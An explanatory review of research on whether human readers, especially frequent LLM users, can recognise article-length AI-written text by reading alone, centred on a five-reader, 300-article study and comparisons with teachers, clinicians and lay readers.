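# Can experienced readers identify long AI-written texts without software?

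## The task and how success is measured

Human detection of AI-generated text means judging, by reading alone, whether a person or a large language model (LLM) wrote a text. LLMs are AI systems that produce text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Teachers, editors and journal reviewers now routinely have to make this judgement, and many use a detector, a program that labels text as human or AI, such as the commercial products Pangram and GPTZero.

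Ramos (2026) concluded in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, from 30 recent studies of text, images and voices, that people in general score close to chance. Experienced readers, meaning people who often use LLMs for writing or editing, can do far better. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had five such readers judge 300 articles separately, and the majority vote was wrong about one. So a panel of experienced readers can identify unedited articles written by 2024 models. The evidence for a single reader is weaker, because the five differed a good deal from one another. There is also less evidence about disguised text, because only 30 of the 300 articles were written by AI with instructions to pass as human.

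### Why AI prose may be recognisable

An LLM generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far, a program picks one according to those probabilities, and the process repeats. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in an enormous body of mostly human writing. This stage produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives.

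Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen texts, here sample answers to instructions. Usually, another stage trains the model towards answers that human raters prefer. Raters tend to like helpful, polished and clearly structured prose. This is a much narrower range of writing than the web contains, and the same target applies to news reports and short stories.

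*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave base models and their post-trained versions the same human-written openings and compared continuations of similar length. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained continuations and 9.2% of the base ones, while GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. These detectors therefore respond mostly to features that come from post-training, and they miss most text written by base models.

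For *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues gave six models about 500 words from each of several thousand human texts and asked for 500 more in the same style, tone and diction. GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("she left, closing the door behind her") at 5.3 times the human rate. It used nominalisations, nouns built from verbs or adjectives such as "development", at 2.1 times the human rate, and the words "camaraderie" and "tapestry" more than 150 times as often as people did. The base versions of Llama 3, Meta's open model, stayed much closer to human habits. Larger models were no more human in style than smaller ones. Companies do not publish their post-training methods in detail, so the researchers could not say which part of post-training produces these habits.

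Fiction shows the same narrowing. Nik Khah (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two small model families through post-training and found that their stories became more predictable after each stage. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) compared model continuations of professional literary fiction with continuations of two less polished kinds of story. Post-training removed more than 90% of the difference in style between the human originals.

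These counts were made by computer, and readers do not count participles. Text that is harder for software to identify can also be easier for people. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019) tested both on text from GPT-2, an older model. When the model could choose only from its 40 most likely next tokens, a software classifier identified the source of 88% of the excerpts, and students who had practised on examples identified 64%. Removing the restriction made the text harder for the software but easier for the students, because the model then made more of the odd word choices that people notice. Measured regularities therefore show that there is something to recognise, but only tests on readers can show whether they use any of it as a cue, a feature taken as a sign of human or AI authorship.

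### Four kinds of text

"AI-written" covers texts with quite different histories, and a result for one kind does not automatically carry over to another.

Unedited AI text is a model's output used without changes or any attempt to hide its origin. For example, someone types a request, copies the answer and hands it in. Most of the good evidence on experienced readers concerns this kind of text.

Paraphrasing means having a model reword an AI-written text. Russell and colleagues did this sentence by sentence, which changed the wording throughout but largely preserved the content and the order of the argument. Paraphrasing takes the user almost no effort, and some software detectors fail to identify the reworded text as AI-written.

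Humanising goes further, because it aims to make readers or software take AI text for human writing. A person can do it by hand or instruct a model to avoid the known marks of AI prose. The term covers any such attempt, however effective, and a weak one may leave most of the cues in place. Success in detecting text humanised by one method therefore doesn't guarantee success with another.

In AI-polished text, a person writes the draft and a model corrects or smooths it. Even a light edit can change the style substantially. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models asked for minimal edits to human essays still raised the use of adjectives by 40–87% and cut pronouns by 31–56%, while human revisers typically changed the use of any such word category by less than 5%. Light edits can also trigger detection software. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports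 that neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015, written before LLMs were available, but after a light AI edit Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%.

A person wrote such an abstract and a model shaped its sentences, so whether flagging it is an error depends on what the rules forbid, which varies. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, compare two leading machine-learning conferences. For 2026, NeurIPS lets authors use AI for language editing without mentioning it, while ICLR requires them to declare it. Polished text therefore needs its own category, which Russell and colleagues did not test. They took their human articles from established American publications and acknowledged that some might contain AI edits they could not see.

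### Counting the two kinds of error

A reader can miss an AI-written text or wrongly accuse a human writer, and two rates measure these errors separately. The true positive rate is the share of AI-written texts that the reader identifies as AI-written. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the reader mistakes for AI-written ones.

Russell and colleagues worked with batches of 60 articles, 30 written by people and 30 by a model. Suppose two readers judge such a batch. The first is cautious and calls an article AI-written only when sure. This reader catches 24 of the 30 AI articles and mislabels none of the human ones. The second is more suspicious and catches all 30, but also labels six human articles as AI-written.

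| | Cautious reader | Suspicious reader |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles called AI-written | 24 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Human articles called AI-written | 0 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

Both readers have the same accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right: 54 out of 60. Accuracy alone doesn't show how they differ, which would matter to a student whose essay was about to go to one of them.

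A miss usually leaves things as they would have been without any check, but a false positive harms someone who has done nothing wrong. In academic publishing, Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia note, a flag can lead to a rejected paper, an integrity investigation or a note in the author's record, and a score alone gives the accused nothing to argue against. They add that a university may care most about false accusations, while a journal may worry more about invented citations entering the literature. False positives are the more harmful error in most accusations against individuals, but an editor who only wants to decide which submissions to read twice can tolerate a fair number of them.

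Accuracy also has the defect of changing with the base rate, the share of AI-written texts among those the reader judges. The base rate in the test batch is 50%. If the same two readers judged 1,000 essays, 50 of them AI-written, and their error rates stayed the same, the cautious reader would catch 40 and accuse nobody wrongly. The suspicious reader would catch all 50 but also wrongly accuse 190 students, so nearly four in five accusations would be false. Someone who labeled every essay human-written without reading it would be 95% accurate.

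Researchers who test software detectors often fix the false positive rate first. The software gives each text a score, and the researchers set the threshold for calling a text AI-written so that only a chosen share of known human texts exceeds it. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) sets that share at 1% and measures success by the true positive rate at that threshold. Researchers can't set a threshold this way for human readers, who answer only "human" or "AI" and each use their own standard, so Russell and colleagues report both the true and false positive rates they observed.

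Small batches also make the false positive rate a coarse measure. With 30 human articles, one wrong accusation changes it by 3.3 percentage points. A reader who in the long run accuses one in twenty innocent writers would still make no false accusations in about one in five batches of 30. A perfect score on one batch is encouraging, but it isn't enough evidence to rely on that reader when someone's degree is at stake.

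### What "long-form" means here

"Long" here means roughly the length of an article. In the test by Russell and colleagues, the human texts were English non-fiction articles from newspapers and magazines. They averaged between about 650 and 795 words, and all were under 1,000. The AI articles averaged between about 625 and 815 words, depending on the model and the method. The test doesn't directly show whether readers could identify AI writing in a thesis or a novel, where an author may also have used a model for only some chapters.

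Compared with the texts in earlier experiments, though, 700 words is long, and the extra length should help readers. Most cues depend on how often something appears. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of the roughly 500-word passages that GPT-4o wrote for Reinhart and colleagues. If two such passages were independent, the chance that at least one contained the word would be 41%. A reader who knows dozens of such habits will find few of them in a paragraph but probably several in an article. A longer text can also contain cues that a single paragraph can't, such as quotations that all sound alike or a conclusion that repeats the opening.

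The longer a human-written text is, the more likely it is to contain words associated with AI, such as "crucial", by chance. Length therefore helps readers who have some sense of how often people write this way, and it may do little for anyone else. The early experiments fit this. The students tested by Ippolito and colleagues had worked through ten examples beforehand, and their accuracy rose as each excerpt grew in stages from 16 tokens to 192. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, untrained participants scored about 52% on news articles of both around 200 and around 500 words. The two studies used different models and texts, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

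### Earlier studies, 2019–2021

Early experiments led to the belief that people cannot detect AI text at all, a belief now mostly of historical interest. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 online workers to judge stories, news articles and recipes, each cut off shortly after 100 words. Guessing would have given 50% accuracy. The workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine texts came from GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time when they came from its successor, GPT-3. Their reasons contradicted one another, with some taking spelling mistakes as proof of a human writer and others as proof of a machine. The researchers then tested three kinds of brief training. The most effective, three practice texts with the answers explained, raised accuracy on GPT-3 to only 55%.

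Even then, results suggested that the average hid differences between readers. Ippolito and colleagues also found that online workers scored around 50%, but their students reached 71.4% on the longest excerpts, and the best students scored 85% or more. The study used GPT-2, whose text was easier to identify than GPT-3's, which explains part of the gap with the later study. They suggested investigating education, comfort with English and longer training as explanations. Daily practice with the models was an unlikely explanation at the time, since ChatGPT was not released until November 2022.

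## The 300-article test of five experienced readers

The best evidence that some people can identify AI writing comes from a single experiment by Russell and colleagues. They released it in January 2025 and published it that July in the proceedings of the Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language technology. To find the upper limit of human performance, they looked for the best readers they could hire rather than a typical sample.

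The test had five batches of 60 articles. Humans wrote half the articles in each batch and AI wrote the other half. Three batches contained unedited AI text, from OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-Pro. In the other two, the researchers disguised the AI articles by paraphrasing them in one batch and humanising them in the other.

### Matching the articles

The 150 human articles came from eight American publications: the Associated Press, *Discover*, *National Geographic*, the *New York Times*, *Reader's Digest*, *Scientific American*, *Smithsonian Magazine* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Most covered subjects such as science, animals, health, history and travel. Russell and colleagues chose this kind of article partly because readers need no special knowledge to judge it, and partly because people who misuse LLMs produce fake articles in large numbers.

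For each human article, a model then wrote a counterpart. The prompt included the original's title, subtitle, publication and approximate length, with instructions to quote relevant experts and use language that a lay reader could follow. One prompt was for an article of about 750 words for the science section of the *New York Times* on why baseball mud is "magical".

This pairing prevented readers from sorting the articles by subject, as they could have if the AI articles had mostly been about technology and the human ones about animals. The articles' lengths, which ranged from 342 to 1,352 words, matched less closely. On average, GPT-4o's articles were 27 words shorter than the human ones in the same batch and Claude's were 82 words shorter, while o1-Pro's were 85 words longer. Because AI articles were shorter in some batches and longer in others, length could not have been a consistent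 cue.

Russell and colleagues describe paired articles as differing only in authorship, which is somewhat generous because the journalist had done interviews and read documents, while the model worked from a headline and a subtitle. An AI article could therefore be thin on facts, and a reader who noticed this would have been detecting missing reporting as much as machine prose. Pasting real notes into the prompt would reduce this difference, but the researchers did not test articles written that way.

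They also generated the articles in two ways. For GPT-4o and Claude, they set the temperature, which controls how random each token choice is, to zero, so the model almost always chose the most probable token. For o1-Pro, they used the ordinary ChatGPT website because outside programs could not yet access the model. The o1-Pro articles are therefore closer to what a normal user would have received.

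### What the readers had to do

The readers saw the articles one at a time in random order. For each, they chose "human" or "AI", rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted the passages that had influenced them and wrote a paragraph explaining the decision.

The first version of Russell and colleagues' paper includes an article from the humanised batch and one reader's explanation for calling it AI-written. The Associated Press had reported on a pilot who drops turkeys to remote Alaskan homes at Thanksgiving, and o1-Pro wrote its own account under the same headline. The reader, a content writer who often used ChatGPT, granted that many of the quotations felt realistic, but objected that the article added needless narration after them, became sentimental in places, and could have used the space for facts about why rural Alaska has so little transport.

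The researchers didn't tell the readers that the articles were paired, and they hid the titles because two articles with the same headline would have revealed it. Both articles in a pair were in the same batch, however, so a reader who saw two pieces about baseball mud could have guessed that one was a copy. Russell and colleagues do not report whether anyone did. Nobody trained the readers or told them which of their verdicts were wrong, so whatever they learned between batches came from reading the articles.

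The researchers estimate that readers completed 8 to 12 articles an hour, or one every five to seven and a half minutes. Each text was about 700 words long, and the time includes writing an explanation. An editor skimming submissions gives each text far less attention. Having to write out reasons may also have made the readers more careful, although the researchers did not test that. A batch took six to eight hours, which readers could spread over up to a week. The basic pay was $2 an article, and bonuses raised the average to $2.82.

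The paper gives the total number of verdicts as both 1,790 and 1,740. The lower total matches the study design, in which five experienced readers judged 300 articles each (1,500 verdicts) and four less experienced readers judged only the first batch (240 verdicts).

### Results on unedited text

The table gives each reader's true positive rate, with the false positive rate in brackets. Russell and colleagues identify the readers by number. The last column also includes the paraphrased and humanised batches, in which the majority vote was right about all 120 articles.

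| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-Pro | All five batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 96.7% (3.3%) | 100% (0%) | 96.7% (6.7%) | 96.7% (6.7%) |
| Annotator 2 | 96.7% (0%) | 80.0% (30.0%) | 90.0% (10.0%) | 88.0% (12.0%) |
| Annotator 3 | 86.7% (6.7%) | 100% (0%) | 16.7% (0%) | 59.3% (2.0%) |
| Annotator 4 | 90.0% (6.7%) | 96.7% (13.3%) | 100% (0%) | 97.3% (6.0%) |
| Annotator 5 | 93.3% (0%) | 93.3% (6.7%) | 93.3% (0%) | 93.3% (1.3%) |
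| Majority vote | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 96.7% (0%) | 99.3% (0%) |

**GPT-4o.** The five readers identified an average of 92.7% of the AI articles in the first batch, and their majority vote was right about all 60 articles. The paper gives their average false positive rate as 3.3% in the text and 4.0% in a table. The individual results match the 3.3% figure, because five of the 150 verdicts on human articles were wrong.

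These scores are high partly because of how the readers were chosen. The researchers had noticed Annotator 1 because of a near-perfect result on this batch, and the other four had to get at least 54 of the same 60 articles right to join the study. The later batches are a fairer test because nobody could be dropped for doing badly on them.

**Claude 3.5 Sonnet.** The second batch tested whether the readers had learned to recognise AI prose in general or only the habits of ChatGPT. All five had used ChatGPT, but only Annotator 5 had used Claude. The majority vote was again correct on every article, and the average true positive rate rose slightly, to 94%. Annotators 1 and 3 got all 60 articles right without having used Claude. Annotator 5 caught 28 of the 30 AI articles, the same number as in every other batch, so having used Claude made no visible difference.

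Annotator 2 did much worse than before, missing six AI articles and mistaking nine human-written articles for AI writing. Russell and colleagues suggest that this reader relied more than the others on words typical of AI and did not know which words Claude overuses. That explains the six misses well but is less convincing for the nine false accusations, since changing the model did not affect the human-written articles. Perhaps the new human articles looked more like AI writing, or perhaps Annotator 2 became more suspicious when the familiar words were missing, but the results don't show which.

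Chance probably doesn't explain why Annotator 2 went from no false accusations in the first batch to nine in this one. If the underlying rate had been the same in both batches, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 500 times. Annotators 4 and 5 also made more false accusations than before, with four and two respectively. Across all five readers, the false positive rate tripled from 3.3% to 10%. The researchers do not discuss this change when they describe the readers as reliable on Claude.

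None of this affected the majority vote, because Annotators 1 and 3 accused nobody and the other three never all accused the same author.

**o1-Pro.** OpenAI released o1 while the study was under way. It works through a problem at length before answering, and none of the readers had encountered this type of model before. The researchers gave o1-Pro the same kind of prompt as the earlier models. Four readers had true positive rates between 90% and 100%, and Annotator 4 got all 60 articles right.

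Annotator 3 caught only five of the 30 AI articles, after making no mistakes on the Claude batch and doing well on the paraphrased batch in between. Annotator 3 missed the others mostly by treating informal touches such as contractions as proof of a human writer. An employer could not have predicted this from the earlier scores. Annotator 3 made no false accusations in this batch either, so an employer who checked only for those would have seen a perfect record.

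The readers were also less sure of themselves on the o1-Pro articles. In the first version of the paper, Russell and colleagues report an average confidence of 4.21 out of 5 for o1-Pro, compared with 4.39 for GPT-4o and 4.38 for Claude. That fall was modest given that the average true positive rate dropped to 79% for o1-Pro, though one reader accounted for nearly all of the drop in that rate.

Because Annotator 3 called almost everything human, a correct majority vote on an AI article usually required three of the other four readers to recognise it. They did so for 29 of the 30. The exception was the AI counterpart of a *Discover* article, about whether the new Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile might find a hidden ninth planet. According to Russell and colleagues, the three readers who relied most on vocabulary and sentence structure did not find enough evidence in either to call it AI-written.

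The article attributes its quotations to real astronomers, which may have helped it pass as human-written, but it also contains familiar signs of AI writing. One astronomer supposedly says, "This isn't just another telescope—it's a new way of doing astronomy", and the last sentence refers to "the human desire to uncover the unseen". The researchers later compiled a guide to AI writing from the readers' own lists of clues, and it includes both the "not this but that" construction and the neat, uplifting ending. The readers knew these signs, but most of them still didn't identify the article as AI-written.

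### The panel and its members

Over all five batches, the majority vote missed one of the 150 AI articles and labeled none of the 150 human-written articles as AI. The most accurate individual reader, Annotator 5, made 12 mistakes in 300 verdicts. Annotator 4 made 13, Annotator 1 made 15, Annotator 2 made 36, and Annotator 3 made 64.

The readers also made different kinds of mistakes. Annotator 4 caught the most AI articles, 97.3%, but mistook 6% of the human-written articles for AI. Annotator 5 caught 93.3% and mistook only 1.3% of the human-written articles, two out of 150, for AI. Annotator 5 would be the better choice for a decision about someone's job or degree. Annotator 3 had a false positive rate of only 2% but missed about two in five AI articles.

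The panel's single error is therefore not a good measure of what an individual experienced reader can do. Three of the five were right about at least 95% of the articles. But someone who hired one of the five at random would have had a one in five chance of getting Annotator 3, and the same chance of getting Annotator 2, who wrongly accused 18 authors of using AI.

The panel's record doesn't rule out a small rate of false accusations. A panel that wrongly accused 2% of human authors in the long run would still get through 150 human articles without a false accusation about one time in 20. The researchers also did not recruit a second panel, so nobody knows how much the result would change with five other people who had passed the same entrance test.

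### Limits of the design

Russell and colleagues do not report whether they told the readers that half of each batch was AI-written. A reader who knew the proportion could keep a tally, and after calling 45 of 60 articles human would have good reason to look at them again. In the guidelines they reproduce, which are worded for short stories, the researchers told readers that the task had no "correct" answer and that they were interested in the readers' perception.

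Annotator 3 probably wasn't aiming for an even split, having called 55 of the 60 articles in the o1-Pro batch human. Annotator 2 called 33 of the articles in the Claude batch AI-written, close to the true number despite 15 mistakes. Annotator 2 may have guessed that the batch was evenly divided, or the total may be a coincidence. Readers in an experiment may well assume an even split without being told, whereas a teacher marking essays has no such starting point.

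Each batch also contained 30 articles that the same model wrote in response to nearly the same request. A reader could pick up that model's habits, even without learning which answers were right. At least one seems to have done so, beginning a comment on an o1-Pro article with "One pattern I've been noticing with AI". An editor who has a single suspicious article can't compare it with 29 others from the same source. The study doesn't show how much seeing many articles by one model helped, because the researchers didn't test readers on isolated articles or on batches that mixed models.

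The human articles were also a narrow selection, all professionally written and edited in American English. Russell and colleagues chose them for their quality and consistent formatting, and list the restriction among the study's limitations. The false positive rates therefore describe how often these readers wrongly accuse professional journalists of using AI. The test doesn't show whether they would accuse students more or less often. Students' mistakes and odd phrasing might look human to the readers, but essays written to a formula might raise suspicion.

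The researchers could not rule out AI edits in the human articles, and such edits may also have affected the false positive rates. Seven of the eight publications supplied only articles from 2023 and 2024, after the release of ChatGPT, and *Smithsonian Magazine*'s went back no further than October 2022. If a journalist had used a model for part of a text and a reader noticed, the study would have counted a correct observation as a false positive. Some of the five readers' 42 false accusations could be of this kind. However, heavy and obvious AI use can't have been common in the human articles, since a majority of the readers did not flag a single one.

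All the AI articles came from three 2024 models, and only the o1-Pro batch showed how well the readers could identify undisguised text from a new type of model.

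## Which readers can tell, and how they were chosen

Four other readers, who rarely used LLMs or did not use them for writing, also judged the first batch, which contained GPT-4o's articles. Russell and colleagues report that these four caught 56.7% of the AI articles on average and wrongly called about 52% of the human ones AI-written. (The paper gives 51.7% in a table and 52.5% in the text, a difference of one verdict in 120.) Overall they were right about 52% of the time, which is close to chance. The five experienced readers averaged about 95% on the same articles.

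The ordinary readers did not seem to notice how badly they were doing. They rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average, not far below the experienced readers' 4.39.

Three of the four did writing or editing work. One was a writer with a doctorate or professional degree, one did transcription, editing and data entry, and one was an English tutor, copywriter and author. None of these three had used LLMs more than a few times. The fourth worked in finance and operations and used ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama daily, but not for writing. In this very small group, neither writing or editing work nor daily LLM use was enough to identify AI text. The paper gives only the group's average, so the finance worker may have done somewhat better or worse than the others.

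### How the researchers selected the panel

The ordinary readers were four of the five people in a pilot study, all hired through the freelancing site Upwork. The fifth, Annotator 1, used LLMs daily, including to edit AI-generated text, and got 58 of the 60 articles right. To find more people like Annotator 1, Russell and colleagues then recruited ten native English speakers who used LLMs frequently, had edited AI-generated text and had a professional background in editing or writing.

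The ten recruits began with five hard articles from the same batch. At most two of the five pilot readers had judged each one correctly, and a recruit needed four right answers to continue. Five recruits passed and went on to the rest of the 60 articles. Four of them reached the required 54 correct answers and joined Annotator 1 on the panel.

The four who qualified could recognise GPT-4o's articles. Someone guessing would pass the five-article screen about 19% of the time, but would have practically no chance of getting 54 out of 60. The other six of the ten recruits did not qualify, although they too had the background that supposedly produces the skill. The study therefore shows that some people who use LLMs often and edit for a living are excellent readers, but not that frequent use makes a reader excellent. An editor's claim to use ChatGPT all the time is not, by itself, much reason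 to trust their verdicts.

Four out of ten is also a rough estimate, because with so few recruits, the true share of such people who could qualify might plausibly be anywhere from one in eight to three in four. Some good readers may have failed the short screen. A recruit who could judge 70% of such hard articles correctly would still fail it nearly half the time, and the five who failed never saw the full batch.

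The selection makes the comparison with ordinary readers look more decisive than it is. The 95% average leaves out the frequent users who failed, while the 52% average includes every ordinary reader who tried. It is fairer to compare how many people in each group qualified, which was five of the eleven frequent users and none of the four ordinary readers. If LLM use made no difference and five of these 15 people just happened to be good at the task, all four ordinary readers would still be among the other ten about 15% of the time. Russell and colleagues accept that some people unfamiliar with LLMs may be reliable readers, but they did not look for any.

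The table shows the entrance batch separately from the four later batches, which are the fairer test. It also includes what the readers told the researchers about themselves.

| | LLM use | Work | Entrance batch | Four later batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Daily | Editing, writing, proofreading | 58 of 60 (96.7%) | 227 of 240 (94.6%) |
| Annotator 2 | Weekly | Editing, proofreading | 59 of 60 (98.3%) | 205 of 240 (85.4%) |
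| Annotator 3 | Daily | Copy-editing, proofreading | 54 of 60 (90.0%) | 182 of 240 (75.8%) |
| Annotator 4 | Weekly | Content writing | 55 of 60 (91.7%) | 232 of 240 (96.7%) |
| Annotator 5 | Weekly | Language teaching | 58 of 60 (96.7%) | 230 of 240 (95.8%) |

The average fell from 94.7% to 89.7%. Some of that drop is probably due to harder articles, since the later batches included disguised text and text from a new type of model. All five readers stayed far above chance, so their skill carried over to articles that were not used to choose them.

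However, the entrance score was a poor predictor of who would do best. Annotator 2 had the highest score on the entrance batch but came fourth afterwards. Annotator 4 passed by one article and then had the highest score. Annotator 3 scored exactly the pass mark and later had the lowest score.

How often the five annotators used LLMs was no better a guide to their accuracy. Only two used them daily, including Annotator 3, although *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicions about authorship in Amazon reviews, describes the panel as people who use LLMs daily for writing. The two best scores on the later batches came from weekly users. Five people are too few to reveal a trend, but nothing here suggests that daily use makes someone better at identifying AI text than weekly use does.

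### Does using LLMs teach people to recognise them?

If familiarity with LLMs produced the skill, heavier users should also score higher in larger groups. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, looked for this pattern among 254 native Czech speakers. They took texts from a collection of many kinds of Czech, including fiction and blogs, gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of each and asked it to continue in the same style. Participants then saw 17 pairs of passages, each about 100 words long. One passage in each pair came from GPT-4o's continuation and the other from the original author's, and participants had to pick the one written by a human.

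The researchers randomly split the participants into two groups. One group learned the right answer after every pair, and the other saw only a summary at the end. Participants who saw only the summary were right 55.4% of the time, slightly better than guessing. Those who learned each answer were right 65.1% of the time, and only they improved as they went along.

Before the test, all participants reported how often they used AI, on an eight-step scale from never to every day. Their answers did not predict accuracy in either group. Milička and colleagues conclude that everyday contact with AI does not by itself make people better at recognising its texts.

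That conclusion is reasonable, but the estimate behind it is imprecise. In the group without feedback, daily users could still have had twice non-users' odds of answering correctly (for example, 64% accuracy against 47%). For this task, the data do rule out a gap anywhere near the one Russell and colleagues found (52% against 95%).

The task was very different, though. A passage of 100 words has room for few cues. Most participants came from a university laboratory's pool of volunteers and students, and their average age was 24. However, participants could compare two passages side by side, which should have made the test easier. Milička and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Chein, Martinez and Barone in which people did better on pairs than on single texts.

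More important, the question about frequency covered every use of AI. A student who has ChatGPT explain statistics every evening counts as a heavy user but may never have revised a paragraph of its prose. One questionnaire item was more closely related to writing. In the feedback group, people who preferred to avoid AI when writing texts that mattered to them did slightly better, not worse. This is weak evidence, because the researchers tested nine attitudes in each of two groups, and about one result of that strength would be expected by chance. They also advise caution.

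In *How different judgment strategies affect accuracy in generative AI text discrimination*, Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked 390 Japanese adults, with a median age of 49, how often they used LLMs for writing, from never to almost every day. Each participant then judged eight comments on government business, one by a person and seven by different AI systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and o1. They recognised 43.7% of the AI texts. Only three of the seven points on the answer scale counted as correct, so someone answering at random would have scored 43%.

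People who often wrote with LLMs had no clear advantage. Participants did differ in underlying ability, but not as much as in Russell and colleagues' 300-article study. Someone one standard deviation above the average would have judged roughly 56% of the texts correctly. The comments were again short, between 476 and 746 Japanese characters, and each person saw only eight, so an unusually good reader would be hard to spot. Even so, this is the most direct test of the experience explanation outside the 300-article study, and it gives that explanation little support.

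*Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), a study of fake product reviews, also found that people familiar with LLMs were no more accurate than others. Younger participants did better, but their greater familiarity with LLMs could not fully explain why.

The evidence on the other side comes from small groups of specialists. Zaitsu and colleagues describe an essay contest run by the medical journal *Stroke*, in which editorial board members struggled to tell human essays from AI ones, but those who had used LLMs did better. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of ChatGPT's and physicians' answers to questions about drug treatment, all three evaluators could reliably tell which were ChatGPT's. The researchers suggest that the evaluators' experience with AI may explain this. But the evaluators also co-wrote the study and may have known that chatbots tend to write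 longer answers.

These studies suggest that ordinary use of LLMs is unlikely to teach people much about recognising short AI-written texts. None of them tested people who edit AI drafts, so they don't show whether years of that work help people recognise whole articles.

### Lecturers, clinicians and surgeons

Universities and journals usually ask people who know the subject to spot AI text. Ramos's review includes several studies that tested such people. In one, 63 German university lecturers judged excerpts resembling student theses and other academic writing. They recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones, so they mistook more than a third of the human texts for AI. In another, 17 admissions readers correctly identified the authorship of medical-school personal statements 56% of the time.

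Extra length seems to help little when readers don't know what to look for. Twenty experienced oral and maxillofacial surgeons read full manuscripts from their own field, about 2,500 words each, and were right 54% of the time. These manuscripts were more than three times as long as the average article in the 300-article test.

In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues, 2025), 45 licensed psychologists and psychotherapists assessed answers to mental-health questions from newspapers. They could not distinguish AI advice from advice by human experts either.

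Specialists can judge whether a text's argument or advice is sound, but this does little to help them identify who wrote it, because a model can often produce sound content too. *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays* tested this more directly with 35 participants, some from medicine and some from the humanities. They saw pairs of medical texts, one by a student and one by an early version of ChatGPT, and chose correctly in 48 of 69 cases, or 70%. The medical experts scored 72% and the humanities experts 65%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Neither familiarity with the topic nor years of teaching made a significant difference.

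Some professionals do better than chance. In *Can educators distinguish between medical student and generative AI‐authored reflections?*, 28 clinical educators each read four short accounts of clinical placements and judged whether a student or AI had written each one. They got an average of 2.7 right, compared with the two expected from guessing. That accuracy is useful for deciding whether to talk to a student but far too low to support an accusation.

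In *Do teachers spot AI?*, Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2024) tested 89 novice and 200 experienced teachers on essays by students and by ChatGPT. Neither group could reliably tell them apart, although knowing how students write should give teachers an advantage. According to Milička and colleagues' summary, experienced teachers did slightly better on high-quality essays but failed on weaker ones, apparently because they did not realise that a model can also write a poor essay.

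In one study in Ramos's review, two raters judged personal statements for a doctoral programme in physical therapy and scored 97% and 99%. Ramos does not report whether the raters used LLMs, so their scores neither support nor undermine the experience explanation. The scores do show that such accurate readers can be found outside panels like the one Russell and colleagues assembled.

Groups with poor averages may still include skilled readers. If seven readers guess and an eighth is right 98% of the time, the group's average is 56%, the same as the admissions readers'. Most studies reported only pooled results, and Ramos could not reconstruct individual scores from them. The studies therefore show that a job title is not a good reason to trust a reader, but they cannot show how many lecturers or surgeons have the skill. Ramos searched only one database, Scopus, and screened the first 1,200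 of 22,541 results. The review does not include the 300-article test, and Ramos warns that it may have missed other work in computer science.

### Confidence without feedback

Many readers who cannot identify AI text believe that they can. Fleckenstein and colleagues found overconfidence in both novice and experienced teachers. In the study of fake product reviews, participants' confidence was well above their accuracy, and the two were unrelated. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) found the same problem with recent models. Participants recognised 43% of the posts that AI had altered, and called another 10.6% "definitely human". They made the opposite mistake less often, calling 5.1% of the human posts "definitely AI".

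The Czech participants who received no feedback did even worse. Their accuracy fell as their confidence rose, and they were right less than half the time when they chose the highest of seven confidence levels. They relied on firm but false beliefs. For instance, they tended to think a human had written the passage they found easier, but that passage was usually GPT-4o's.

Several people in this group were wrong so consistently that they would have done better by guessing. A reader can only be wrong that often by noticing a real difference between the texts and mistaking which kind is AI-written. A few corrections could teach such a reader which is which. No one in the feedback group showed this pattern.

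Feedback left people's average confidence about the same, at 4.3 out of 7 without it and 4.2 with it. But it changed which answers they were confident about, so that people who felt sure were now usually right. People seldom get this kind of feedback at work. A teacher may never learn that a student they suspected was honest, and will almost certainly never learn that an essay they passed was written by AI. Milička and colleagues worry that a teacher's false confidence could lead to an unjust accusation.

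### Where the skill could come from

Exposure to AI prose is the simplest explanation for why some readers recognize it, but its effect may depend on whether they know which text is AI-written. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that seeing more of the mixture of human and AI text online does not improve detection, and may even make AI text seem more human. Online, readers rarely learn which text is which. People who ask a model for a draft know that the model wrote it, so this kind of exposure could well teach them more. However, the finance worker in the pilot had it daily and was still in the group that scored near chance.

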